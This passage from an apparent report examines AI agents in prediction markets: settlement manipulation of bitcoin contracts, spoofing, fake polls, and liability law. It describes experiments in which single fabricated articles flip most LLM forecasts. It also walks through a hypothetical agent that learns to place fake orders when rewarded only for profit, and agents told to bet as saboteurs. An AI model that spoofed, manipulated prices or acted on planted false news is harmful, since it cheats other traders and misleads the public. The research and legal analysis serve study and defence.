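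The whale formula also applies to a crowd of AI agents with the same bias. Spiro found a bias toward Yes of 7 to 14 percentage points. If agents with that bias held 40 percent of the money and everyone else was accurate, the price would be about 3 to 6 cents too high, even without a manipulator.

Smart and colleagues also let bettors take the market price into account. When a whale had 30 percent of the money, small or moderate reliance on the price barely affected the recovery. Complete reliance slowed the recovery and made the price swing up and down. This suggests that AI agents could use prices as evidence without doing much harm, provided they also gave weight to their own research.

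### Moving bitcoin in the last ten seconds

Traders in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract appear to have manipulated the event they were betting on. An Up contract pays a dollar if bitcoin's price after five minutes is at least as high as it was at the start. Until August 2026, the result depended on single readings from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Someone who held Up contracts could buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to lift the final reading above the first. This didn't require tampering with Chainlink, because bitcoin's price did rise briefly.

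Dai, Jia and Yu looked for this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (first released in June 2026). They compared the summer of 2025, before Polymarket offered such contracts, with the eight weeks after the five-minute contract launched in February 2026. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds was 50 percent larger, relative to earlier in the same five minutes.

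The extra trading was concentrated in close contests, where it could change the result. In the last ten seconds, trading rose almost four times as much when Up cost between 40 and 60 cents as when one side was clearly ahead. In these close contests, about a quarter of bitcoin's final move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would usually last longer.

Dai and colleagues then selected the 10 percent of contracts with the largest final burst of bitcoin trading relative to trading earlier in the same five-minute contract. They chose these 1,613 contracts without using their prices or results. When one side had at least a 90 percent chance on Polymarket and the burst went against it, that side lost 34 percent of the time. In the other contracts, such favorites lost only 1 percent of the time.

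Late news could also explain that comparison, since it could cause both a burst of trading and an upset. Hedging is another innocent explanation, because a market maker that has sold Up contracts might buy bitcoin to protect itself. Dai and colleagues reply that a nearly decided contract hardly responds to bitcoin's price, so its seller has almost nothing to hedge. They add that a hedger would normally buy bitcoin throughout the five minutes instead of all at the end.

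The strongest evidence of manipulation came from a rule change. On August 7, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported the findings, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and a week later it lengthened the averaging period to 60 seconds. Moving the price in the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect. The extra bitcoin trading in close contests disappeared, although there was no reason for news to stop arriving in those seconds. Upsets also became rare, but this is weaker evidence of manipulation because averaging also reduces the effect of honest late trades.

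The estimate of the harm is less certain. Dai and colleagues labeled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the suspicious contracts and made at least $2,000 from them overall. The 821 wallets that qualified made $8.2 million in those contracts over eight weeks, before fees. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. The 821 wallets roughly broke even in other contracts, which is consistent with profiting from manipulation. But selecting wallets that had merely been lucky in the suspicious contracts would produce the same pattern, and the study couldn't connect the wallets to the bitcoin trades because the Binance data don't identify traders.

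Ordinary buyers of Up could lose even when nobody pushed bitcoin's price. In Dai and colleagues' model, bitcoin dealers see that someone has bought Up and suspect that any late purchase of bitcoin is an attempt to push the price up. They therefore raise bitcoin's price less than they otherwise would, and Up wins less often than the price its buyers paid implied.

Better forecasting wouldn't have removed the problem. An AI agent that recognized a likely push could include it in its forecast, avoid the contract or join in. Polymarket's market makers mostly avoided such contracts. In the last ten seconds of close contests, the number of contracts on offer near the market price fell by about 64 percent compared with contests that were nearly decided. The study doesn't show whether AI agents were responsible for the pushes. The 921 wallets labeled manipulators in the weeks before the rule change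 traded about 20 of these contracts a day on average, which suggests automation but doesn't prove it.

Changing the contract worked better. Polymarket's fifteen-minute bitcoin contract used the same type of settlement price, but the final burst of trading grew by only 7 percent and left no detectable reversal. A longer contract gives ordinary trading more time to move bitcoin so far from its starting price that a small push can't change the winner. Switching to a 60-second average price had a larger effect. The 921 wallets made $7.4 million from suspicious contracts in the 79 days before the switch, and $8,000 in 79 days with the average in place. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because Dai and colleagues had chosen the wallets for their earlier profits.

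### Fake orders and learning programs

A trader can also mislead others without buying anything, by posting orders and planning to cancel them before anyone accepts, so that supply or demand looks larger than it is. This is called spoofing, and it differs from the wash trading discussed earlier because the offers are false, not the trades. Regulators treat spoofing as illegal.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a test of spoofing (placing fake orders) over 1,160 simulated market days. The market had 500 traders who made partly random offers, 500 who compared the price with their own valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted price movements from the order book. The fake orders hurt the fast traders and indirectly helped the other thousand, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit the others.

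This simulation was not of a prediction market, but it suggests which AI agents would be vulnerable to spoofing. An agent that treats a large order for Yes as a sign of inside knowledge could follow it and make a bad trade, while one that forecasts unemployment from economic data has little reason to react. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, waiting offers were more trustworthy than completed trades, because the manipulators mainly distorted trades. That may not hold against spoofers, who distort the offers.

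Programs might also learn to spoof without being told to. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models spoofing with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error approach that includes Q-learning, to study what encourages a trader to manipulate. If profit is the only reward, a program is rewarded for profitable fake orders just as it is for profitable real ones. An owner could therefore end up with a manipulative agent without asking for one, which would make intent harder to prove.

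This risk depends on how the agent learns. The agents in *Prediction Arena* could read notes on their past trades, but the underlying models were not retrained on their profits and losses. Training a model directly on trading profits would reinforce any profitable tactic, including manipulation, much more strongly. None of these studies tested whether a leading language model would discover spoofing as a tactic in an event-contract market.

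Language models can be told to manipulate markets. In some of their markets, Begin and colleagues instructed agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. In one version, the surrounding program skipped the bet when the right answer's price was already above a set limit, which saved the agent's money for markets that were still undecided. The best limit they found was 65 cents. Because an agent has to know the right answer to bet against it, a more accurate model could be a more effective saboteur.

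## False information and the public use of market prices

Someone who distorts a price by trading must buy contracts, and better-informed traders can profit by pushing the price back. Spreading false news can cost much less. If traders believe the news, they move the price with their own money, and it also misleads some of the people who would have corrected the price. AI agents are an obvious target because they read a lot of news before they trade. The prices they help to set then appear on television, in search results and in other agents' research.

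### A fake poll in Los Angeles

In August 2026 an unknown polling firm, Median Strategies, published fake polls of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Nevada's race for governor, and the Los Angeles mayoral race. Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old graduate, then told the Guardian that he had created the firm alone to see whether fake polls would spread, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*. Berkemeyer reports in *Meet The Fraud Pollster Who Boosted Socialist With Fake Stats* that Prakash had help from AI.

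The Los Angeles poll put Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her challenger, Nithya Raman. The California Post covered it on August 13, and Bass's campaign shared it. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that a Bass contract on Kalshi rose from about 63 cents to 65 within 15 minutes of Median's post. Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, followed the prices for longer and found that they rose on Kalshi from 64.3 cents to a peak of 67.2, and on Polymarket from 61 cents the day before the poll to 70 early on August 17. The Kalshi price fell after the Los Angeles Times exposed the poll. The effect may therefore have lasted about four days, though other news about the race could explain part of the rise.

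Even with perfect timing, a trader who accepted other people's offers on Kalshi would not have profited from this. Buying at 64.3 cents and selling at 67.2 gains 2.9 cents a contract, but the two taker fees come to about 3.1 cents. The same plan on Polymarket could have made 9 cents before fees, but there may not have been enough buyers, since a typical trade on the race that week was under $10.

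About 20 Polymarket accounts traded thousands of contracts in Bass's favor six minutes after a post about the poll, according to Peoples and colleagues. The timing doesn't show whether automated traders reacted first. A simple script could have bought within a second. An AI agent that read several pages first might have taken six minutes, but so might a person.

Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi looked through Prakash's account and found no trades on the races in his polls, and that a Polymarket employee said he didn't seem to have an account there. The Polymarket check is weak evidence because people can trade anonymously on Polymarket's overseas platform. Prakash says nobody placed bets on the races. Dayen argues that a fake poll has no plausible purpose except to move a market, but found no clear sign of a large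 purchase followed by a sale.

Kalshi's spokesman called election markets "a filter for misinformation", since traders lose money when they act on bad information, and said that the markets barely reacted. Kalshi's price did move only a few cents, while some news outlets reported the poll as real. But the price stayed up until a newspaper reporter exposed the poll. The New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne filtered better than the market, as they had already left the poll out of their databases because Median didn't answer basic questions about its work.

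The Wisconsin and Nevada polls had no discernible effect on prices. For Wisconsin, this may not mean that traders were skeptical, because a favorable poll can't add much to a price that is already near a dollar. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that the fake poll put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead, but she was already the clear favorite. Both platforms gave her about a 95 percent chance of winning before she lost by less than half a percentage point, according to Fortune (2026).

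### Other cases, and how common they are

A misread screenshot had a much larger effect in November 2025. A Polymarket contract paid out if Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, sold any of it by the start of 2026. A blockchain data site showed transfers of the company's bitcoin in red, and some people took them for sales. The contract was available for 3 cents that day before its price rose to as much as 45 cents, according to Protos' *Traders earned 10x on fake news that Strategy sold bitcoin*. The mistake also affected the stock market, where Strategy's shares fell in premarket trading. The rumor probably mattered more than the Los Angeles poll because a sale would have settled the contract at once, while a poll taken almost three months before an election is weak evidence even when it's real. Protos' account doesn't establish whether bots bought first.

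False information can also enter a market through the source that settles a contract. French police have investigated suspected tampering with a weather device after an odd Polymarket bet, according to an NPR headline carried by KVCR.

These cases don't show how often false information moves prices. Reporters hear about hoaxes that somebody exposes, and they rarely write about false stories that traders ignored. There are also far too many markets for reporters to watch. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races, and 87 percent of them held under $10,000. A false story could double the price in one of these without anyone noticing. A better study would collect false claims from fact-checkers before looking at any prices, then compare the contracts the claims concerned with similar ones they didn't.

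### How language models treat a false article

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested how easily false news misleads AI forecasters. They used a language model to write one false news article for each of 308 prediction-market questions, then gave the articles to four leading models. Of the forecasts that were on the other side of 50 percent before the model read the article, 74 percent switched to the side the article supported. The rate was 51 percent for sports, 83 percent for economics and 88 percent for politics.

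Zhang and Stadie also tested genuine articles, because any new article might change a forecast. These moved 17 percent of forecasts across the 50 percent line. The false articles moved 52 percent when the total includes forecasts that already agreed with them, so most of their effect came from the false claim.

The models couldn't reliably tell false articles from genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time, the models called 98 percent of the false ones fabricated, but also 46 percent of the genuine ones. An agent that discarded every article it flagged would lose nearly half its genuine news. If one article in 20 were false, only about a tenth of the flagged articles would be false.

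Systems that searched more thoroughly were more likely to find the false article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions. On prediction-market questions, the two systems found the article in 83 to 98 percent of runs, while a system that searched only once found it in 23 to 33 percent. On political questions, the two systems then reversed 63 and 74 percent of the forecasts that had opposed the article. The real risk is probably lower, because the systems searched an archive of a few thousand passages, and a single article is harder to find on the whole web.

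An owner might not notice the problem from the agent's record. A false article that favors Yes makes the forecast better whenever the answer turns out to be Yes, so average accuracy hardly changed in the experiment. The strongest combination of defenses that Zhang and Stadie tested blocked the simplest attacks, but it discarded 39 percent of the genuine news and required control over the archive, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

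Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found similar effects in small open models. One machine-written article flipped 56 percent of the opposing forecasts, and it made no difference whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure site. The models also rated the machine-written articles more relevant than real news, at 5.8 against 3.4 on a six-point scale. These models forecast poorly even before the attack, with Brier scores of 0.18 to 0.25, worse than the 0.13 they would have scored by giving every event a 15 percent chance. But the leading models in Zhang and Stadie's experiment were easy to mislead too.

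Neither experiment involved trading, and an agent that relies mostly on the market price would be harder to mislead. Suppose a false article raises the agent's own forecast from 30 to 80 percent while the contract costs 30 cents. If the agent gives its own forecast a weight of 0.2, its combined estimate rises only to 40 percent, and under the Kelly rule it stakes one seventh of its account instead of five sevenths. This protection weakens once other traders have acted on the same article, because the price then reflects it too.

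### Counting one report several times

Consider a false report that a wave of layoffs is about to push unemployment above 5 percent. It could spread through the market in four steps:

1. An AI agent reads the report and buys Yes.
2. The price rises from 30 cents to 46.
3. A news site or an AI-written summary covers the rise and gives the layoffs as the reason.
4. Other agents find the report, the higher price and the story about the price. They treat these as separate pieces of evidence and buy more.

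Suppose a report like this is twice as likely to appear if unemployment will pass 5 percent as if it will not. By Bayes' rule, reading it should double the odds once. An agent that starts from the 46-cent price, which already reflects the report, and doubles the odds again has counted the report twice. An agent that also treats the story about the price as new evidence counts the report a third time.

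| Times counted | Odds of Yes to No | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 46% |
| 2 | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| 3 | 24 to 7 | 77% |

The price would reach 77 cents only if agents that made this mistake had nearly all the money. If they had a fifth of it and everyone else stayed at 46 percent, the wealth-weighted average would be about 52 cents. That would still be 22 cents too high, since a report known to be false should leave the estimate at 30 percent.

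Rewritten articles cause the same problem. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) applies the formula for the effective number of independent forecasters to sources that share an origin. If five websites rewrite one report and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the five versions together provide about as much information as 1.1 independent reports. An agent that counted all five separately would estimate 93 percent, when the correct estimate is about 48 percent. Ignoring every repeat isn't quite right either, because two reporters at the same press conference may notice different things.

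People can count the same evidence twice when they consult an AI that has read the same news as they have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. In the model, the overlap makes the AI's advice less valuable, and double counting then makes the person's decision worse.

Polymarket has already published false explanations for real price movements. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, examined the AI-written timelines on 152 Polymarket markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that the timelines contained 353 links to Associated Press stories that didn't exist. One entry falsely announced that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president and described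 how investors had reacted. Another credited the Financial Times with a report that the United States and Iran had reached a deal. The newspaper had written only that they were getting closer to one, and the link led to a site in a pro-Russian influence network.

Polymarket labels the timelines as experimental and says they play no role in resolution. The label may help a careful human reader, but an agent that collects text from the page could miss it. There is no published case of one false claim going through all four steps, so it's unclear how often the full loop occurs.

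### How prices reach the public

The Roosevelt Institute's *Prediction Markets Across Sports, Media, and Finance* (2026) examined the 20 largest communications companies in the S&P 500 and found that five used prediction-market data or products. These were the parent companies of Google, Facebook, CNBC, CNN and Fox News. The 20 companies also include phone companies and game makers, so the share among large news businesses is higher than a quarter. Outside the top 20, the Wall Street Journal and other Dow Jones publications show Polymarket's prices.

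Some of these partnerships connect prices to AI systems. Google Finance answers questions about future events with current probabilities from Kalshi and Polymarket. X shows Polymarket's data on its social network, and its AI, Grok, explains price changes on Polymarket. The same price can therefore reach a reader or an agent through several routes that look independent.

The Roosevelt Institute, which wants tighter regulation, argues that each new partnership makes the prediction market industry harder to regulate later. It found that the industry had partnerships with three of the five major US sports leagues. Among the 20 largest financial companies in the S&P 500, only Morgan Stanley, which has invested in Kalshi, was materially involved. Several large firms outside that group, including Robinhood and Interactive Brokers, were already heavily involved.

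Prices may also affect the elections they are supposed to forecast. Voters and donors treat prices as a sign of how a candidate is doing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some broadcasters show them on the same screen as polls, as Santa Clara University notes, though polls measure support and prices estimate the chance of winning. A candidate with 52 percent support in a poll may have an 80 percent chance of winning, and a viewer who mistakes the 80 percent for vote share will expect a landslide.

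In June 2026, some paid influencers treated market odds as evidence of election fraud. The Republican Spencer Pratt looked strong on the night of the Los Angeles mayoral primary, partly because election officials there tend to count Republican votes first. His prospects faded over the following days, and sponsored posts then spread conspiracy theories about the count. Pearl (2026), in *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts*, reports that Kalshi had some of these posts removed, while similar posts linked to Polymarket stayed up. Both companies later tried to restrain their influencers, according to LAist.

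The platforms have spread false news themselves. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* (2026) reports that Polymarket's account on X claimed deportations would cost Minnesota a seat in Congress, and that the Department of Homeland Security amplified the claim before Polymarket deleted it. The Tow Center identified at least 11 news-style accounts with ties to Polymarket, many of which had posted false or misleading claims. Together they drew more than three times as many views as Polymarket's own account, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026).

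The industry replies that prices correct errors faster than polls or pundits do. *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026), by the law firm Katten and the economic consultancy NERA, cites academic studies in support. Kalshi cites the Los Angeles primary, in which a trader spent more than $1 million on Pratt and moved the odds for only nine seconds. But Kalshi chose that example, and randomized bets on Manifold moved prices for weeks. The Pratt trade was also a large purchase without any news to justify it, and informed traders can safely bet against such a purchase. A fake poll gives them a reason to think the new price is right. Prices can recover quickly from a false story once somebody knows it's false, but it may still take a reporter to find that out.

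### Disputed results and AI judges

Even after an event is over, traders can disagree about what happened. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace with Iran was stuck because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" peace, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026). A month later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit that alleges Polymarket's process for deciding such questions is open to manipulation.

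Disputes are rare but can involve a lot of money. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found that 558 of about 140,000 Polymarket events (0.4 percent) up to October 2025 were disputed. These had $972 million in trading volume, over a fifth of it from the contract on Zelenskyy's suit.

Wen and colleagues asked five language models to settle 259 of these disputes using information from before UMA's final decision. The best model agreed with UMA 90 percent of the time and the worst 71 percent. Agreement doesn't prove that a model was right, because UMA may itself be wrong, as traders said it was in the Zelenskyy case. The models were also poor at predicting which events would lead to disputes. Given only the rules and dates, the best one was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

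Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, most of them presumably routine. Three models voting separately matched Kalshi's result 83.4 percent of the time, one percentage point better than the best model alone. Letting them debate reduced this to about 76 percent, because confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models' errors were correlated (0.53 to 0.69), so when one model was wrong, the others were often wrong too.

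Kota proposes letting AI settle only the questions on which all the models agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. This would have covered 47 percent of the questions with 97.9 percent accuracy. About 12 of the roughly 560 contracts settled this way would have been wrong, which is a lot if traders cannot appeal. Kota used inexpensive models, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

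An AI judge that searches the news could be misled by the same false articles as an AI forecaster. If both accepted a false report, the price would rise and the contract would pay out as though the report were true. A calibration check would count this as a successful forecast, because it compares prices with the judge's rulings. Contracts that depend on a single official figure, like the unemployment rate, are less exposed, since the judge only has to read the figure from the agency's website.

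## Enforcement cases and responsibility for an agent's trades

US law already bans most of the tactics in the last two sections, including fake orders, lies told to move a price, and trading on stolen secrets. Nearly all of these bans depend on what the trader intended or knew. If an AI agent discovers a fake-order tactic by itself, its owner may have wanted only a profit, and courts don't attribute a state of mind to a program.

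### What the law bans

The legal term for the required state of mind is scienter. The Commodity Exchange Act demands more of it for some violations than for others:

| Conduct | Provision | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | Sections 6(c)(3) and 9(a)(2) | Intent to create an artificial price |
| Spoofing | Section 4c(a)(5) | Intent to cancel the order before it trades |
| Deception, including misuse of confidential information | Section 6(c)(1) and CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness |
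| Theft and use of nonpublic federal information | Section 4c(a)(4)(C) | Knowledge or recklessness about what the information is |

Price manipulation is the hardest violation to prove. The CFTC must show that the trader could influence the price, that the price became artificial, that the trader caused this, and that the trader intended to cause it.

Canceling orders isn't illegal in itself. Honest market makers cancel most of theirs because they update their quotes whenever news arrives. The spoofing ban covers only trading on registered exchanges, which include Kalshi but not Polymarket's overseas platform.

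Rule 180.1 is the broadest ban. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, explain that it covers intentional or reckless fraud and misleading statements connected with a swap, a futures contract or a commodity sale. Recklessness means carelessness so extreme that it's hard to believe the person didn't see the danger, so ordinary negligence isn't enough. Someone who publishes a fake poll to move a contract they hold could break this rule. It's harder to connect the lie to a trade if the person who published it never trades and had some other purpose.

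Trading on private knowledge does not by itself break the rule. A retailer whose sales are collapsing may buy Yes in the unemployment market, even though nobody else has seen its figures. An employee who secretly uses the same figures for a personal bet probably breaks the law, because the employee owes the retailer a duty of confidence. Levin and colleagues distinguish this use of private information from the risk that traders can influence the event they bet on.

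A stricter provision, section 4c(a)(3), bans federal employees from using information from their jobs to trade futures, options or swaps for personal gain. Lawyers call this and the ban on using stolen government information the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the star of *Trading Places*, a film about trading on a stolen crop report.

### The cases so far

On February 25, 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff published an advisory about two traders whom Kalshi had already punished. Alston & Bird's *Key Takeaways from CFTC FAQs, Interpretive Guidance, MOUs, and No-Action Relief* (2026) describes both cases. Kalshi suspended a political candidate for five years and made him pay a little over $2,000 for betting on his own candidacy. Artem Kaptur, an editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast, traded about $4,000 on contracts about MrBeast's videos. GBH (2026) reports that Kalshi's investigators noticed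 his "near-perfect trading success" on bets with low odds. Kalshi suspended him for two years and made him pay about $20,000. The CFTC said that both traders had potentially violated Rule 180.1, but the advisory created no new duties.

Kalshi has also pursued much smaller trades. Ezekiel Enriquez, a candidate in a Texas congressional primary, bought less than $100 of contracts on his own race. According to the law firm Lowenstein, he cooperated and settled for a five-year suspension and a $784 penalty.

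Later cases involved more money. Gabriel Perez, who operated the White House teleprompter, must pay $172,000 for using Kalshi to bet on what President Trump would say in speeches, according to CBS News' *Ex-White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for insider bets*.

George Santos, a former congressman, bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) states that he then made public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading, to move the price of contracts he intended to buy. His profit was $17,839.57. Kalshi banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times that amount. The CFTC settled its own case for $35,000, according to Law360's *CFTC Fines George Santos Over Prediction Market Trades*. *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former Congressman George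 Santos* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the agency also banned him from trading for three years.

The most serious case is against Gannon Van Dyke, an Army special forces soldier who helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. The indictment alleges that Van Dyke spent $33,934 in 13 trades on Polymarket in the week before the raid and made $409,881, about 12 times his stake. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) calls the criminal and civil cases the first in which the Justice Department or the CFTC alleged insider trading on a prediction market. The cases also include the first insider-trading charges under the Eddie Murphy rule.

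Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that the charges under commodities law should fail because the Maduro contracts weren't swaps. Prosecutors replied that the contracts "are inherently economic" and are swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, according to Tupikova (2026), *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*. The judge refused to dismiss the case. Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* also raises the question of whether military secrets count as property under the fraud laws. Jury selection began on December 7, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026). The defense plans to argue that people did not widely regard such trading by soldiers as illegal. Prosecutors want the judge to limit that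 argument unless Van Dyke can show that he knew of other soldiers' bets when he made his own. This dispute is about what Van Dyke believed, and evidence of belief may not exist when an agent picks the trade.

More cases are likely. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports on the exchange's referrals, and *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reports on a case involving an accounting firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission is also watching contracts on company earnings, according to *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026).

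In all of these cases the alleged wrongdoing is a person's own, and none depended on a decision by an AI agent. But the way exchanges find suspects could cause trouble for agents. Kalshi noticed Kaptur because he won improbable bets. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October Kalshi examined [some small long-shot bets] that had correctly predicted the next White House press secretary.

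Luck alone can produce such a record. If a million customers each bought five unrelated contracts with a 10 percent chance of paying out, about ten customers would win all five. A good forecasting agent would look suspicious even more often, so an exchange also needs to know who owns the account and what that person could have known.

### An agent that learns to place fake orders

Suppose an owner tells an agent to maximize profit in the unemployment market and retrains it on its results. Yes contracts are on offer at 30 cents. The agent offers to sell 20,000 of them, and other programs treat the order as evidence against Yes and cut their own offers to 28 cents. The agent then buys 2,000 contracts at that price and cancels its large order. This saves it $40, or $2,000 a day if it does this 50 times a day.

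If the owner had asked for this tactic, the case would be easy. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the spoofing ban, went to prison even though a program placed every order. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted orders that would work as decoys.

Our owner asked only for profit. On the first day, the owner probably hasn't broken the spoofing ban, because no person intended to cancel the orders. Recklessness is also hard to show if the owner tested the agent sensibly and nothing in the tests suggested a problem.

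The owner's legal position gets worse as evidence of spoofing accumulates. After a month, the records might show that the agent canceled 99 percent of its large orders just after trading in the opposite direction. An owner who saw this, or received a warning from Kalshi, and let the agent continue could be reckless under Rule 180.1. The CFTC has applied that rule to spoofing, in addition to the specific ban, on the theory that a fake order misleads people about whether the trader wants to trade. An owner who understood the tactic and let the agent keep using it for the money would be close to intending the spoofing.

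A language model may also leave a written explanation of its trades, such as a note that a large sell order should frighten other traders. The note wouldn't prove what the owner intended, and a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its decision. But an owner who had read the note would have difficulty claiming to be surprised by the model's trading.

A similar problem arises when an owner gives an agent access to both a work inbox and a trading account, and the agent trades on an unpublished earnings report from the inbox. The owner owes the employer a duty of confidence, and giving the agent both kinds of access created an obvious opportunity to breach it. That looks more reckless than failing to predict a new trading tactic.

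### Developers, brokers and exchanges

A developer who sells the agent can be liable for aiding and abetting a violation only if they knowingly helped with it. This is difficult to prove even when the software is well suited to spoofing. Jitesh Thakkar wrote a program that the trader Navinder Sarao used to spoof futures markets. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. The developer of a general language model is even less likely to be liable, because they may not know that anyone is trading with it.

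Selling a trading agent may require registration as a commodity trading advisor, a person paid to advise others on trading futures or swaps. The CFTC exempts sellers who give every customer the same advice and don't direct customers' accounts. A newsletter normally qualifies. A service whose agent trades for customers without asking them about each order probably doesn't, because the CFTC's definition of directing an account covers trades made without the client's specific authorization. Software that customers run themselves is harder to classify. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit let the agency require registration from the seller of a program whose customers were supposed to follow its buy and sell signals mechanically, and customers using an AI agent have even less to decide.

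In March 2026, CFTC staff let Phantom, which makes cryptocurrency wallet software, pass users' orders to brokers and exchanges without registering as an introducing broker, a firm that brings in customers' orders. Alston & Bird report that the relief has ten conditions, including risk disclosures and record-keeping. The relief applies only to Phantom, whose users choose their own trades, so a company whose software chooses trades for its users has little basis for relying on it.

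Brokers have a duty that doesn't depend on intent. CFTC Rule 166.3 requires registered firms to diligently supervise how their staff handle customer accounts, and a firm can break the rule even if nobody proves manipulation. A broker that ignored repeated alerts about our agent would risk liability. If the broker supplied the agent, as Robinhood plans to do for its customers, it would be harder to treat the agent's conduct as solely the customer's responsibility.

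Traders who sue an exchange for failing to enforce its rules have to prove bad faith, but the CFTC doesn't have to in its own cases. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that the exchange and the agency both police trading, so the agency can act if an exchange doesn't.

Kalshi allows automated trading, and our owner may be easier to hold responsible under its rules than under the statute. Rule 5.17(n) covers activity that is intended to manipulate the market or "has the effect of" doing so, so Kalshi could argue that the owner broke the rule without meaning to. But the rule also refers to manipulation "in violation of" sections of the Act that require a particular state of mind, so the owner could reasonably disagree. Kalshi can still suspend an account without proving a case in court, and suspending a harmful agent quickly matters more than imposing a fine two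 years later.

### Cline's case for looking at design and training

Stevie Michelle Cline, a lawyer at an AI company, argued in a letter to the CFTC in March 2026 that existing law leaves an "intent gap". Cline (2026) reasons that an agent can learn manipulation without any person choosing it, in which case the usual evidence of intent, such as messages between traders, won't exist. She cites experiments in which spoofing worked against learning programs, and others in which programs learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

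Cline also worries that many agents could distort prices together without any agreement. One of her sources, a model of herd behavior by Rama Cont and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, is weak support because its traders form groups whose members all make the same decision. She also criticizes CFTC staff for assuming that contracts with broad outcomes are hard for one actor to manipulate, arguing that many similar agents could have the same effect as one large actor. But the staff were discussing the settlement value, and a thousand agents could push the price of our unemployment contract to 60 cents without changing the unemployment rate.

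Her solution, "upstream scienter", is to look for fault in earlier human decisions:

1. In design, did the developer reward short-term profit without any constraint against manipulation?
2. In training, did the simulated market reward placing and canceling orders aggressively, or fail to penalize it?
3. In deployment, did somebody put the agent into a live market without monitoring, limits or a way to shut it off?

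Courts have already looked at how a trading program was made to decide what a trader intended or knew. Coscia's conviction relied on what he had asked his programmer to build. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide what the trader knew, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. Those programs always gave the same response to the same input, so their programmer could in principle work out what they would do, which a learning agent's developer often can't.

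The gap in liability for an agent's trades is narrower than Cline's letter suggests. She rejects three existing routes to liability, but she describes manipulation cases as requiring specific intent and doesn't discuss recklessness, which is enough under Rule 180.1. An owner who deploys a profit-seeking agent without monitoring it, after published research has shown that such agents can learn to manipulate, may already be reckless. The argument for recklessness gets stronger as the risk becomes more widely known.

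She dismisses willful blindness, the doctrine that treats people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as though they knew it. Her reason is that a developer may never have imagined the manipulation. That is right for an honest developer, but it doesn't help an owner who suspects what the agent is doing and stops reading its logs.

Her objection to employer liability is stronger. The Act attributes the conduct of an "agent, or other person" to whoever they act for, but a program isn't a person. US agency law generally treats software as its user's instrument, so the orders are the owner's own. The owner has to honor the trades and bear the losses, but attributing the orders to the owner doesn't create an intent that nobody had. A California law in force since January 2026 is similar. It stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but plaintiffs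 must still prove the rest of their claim.

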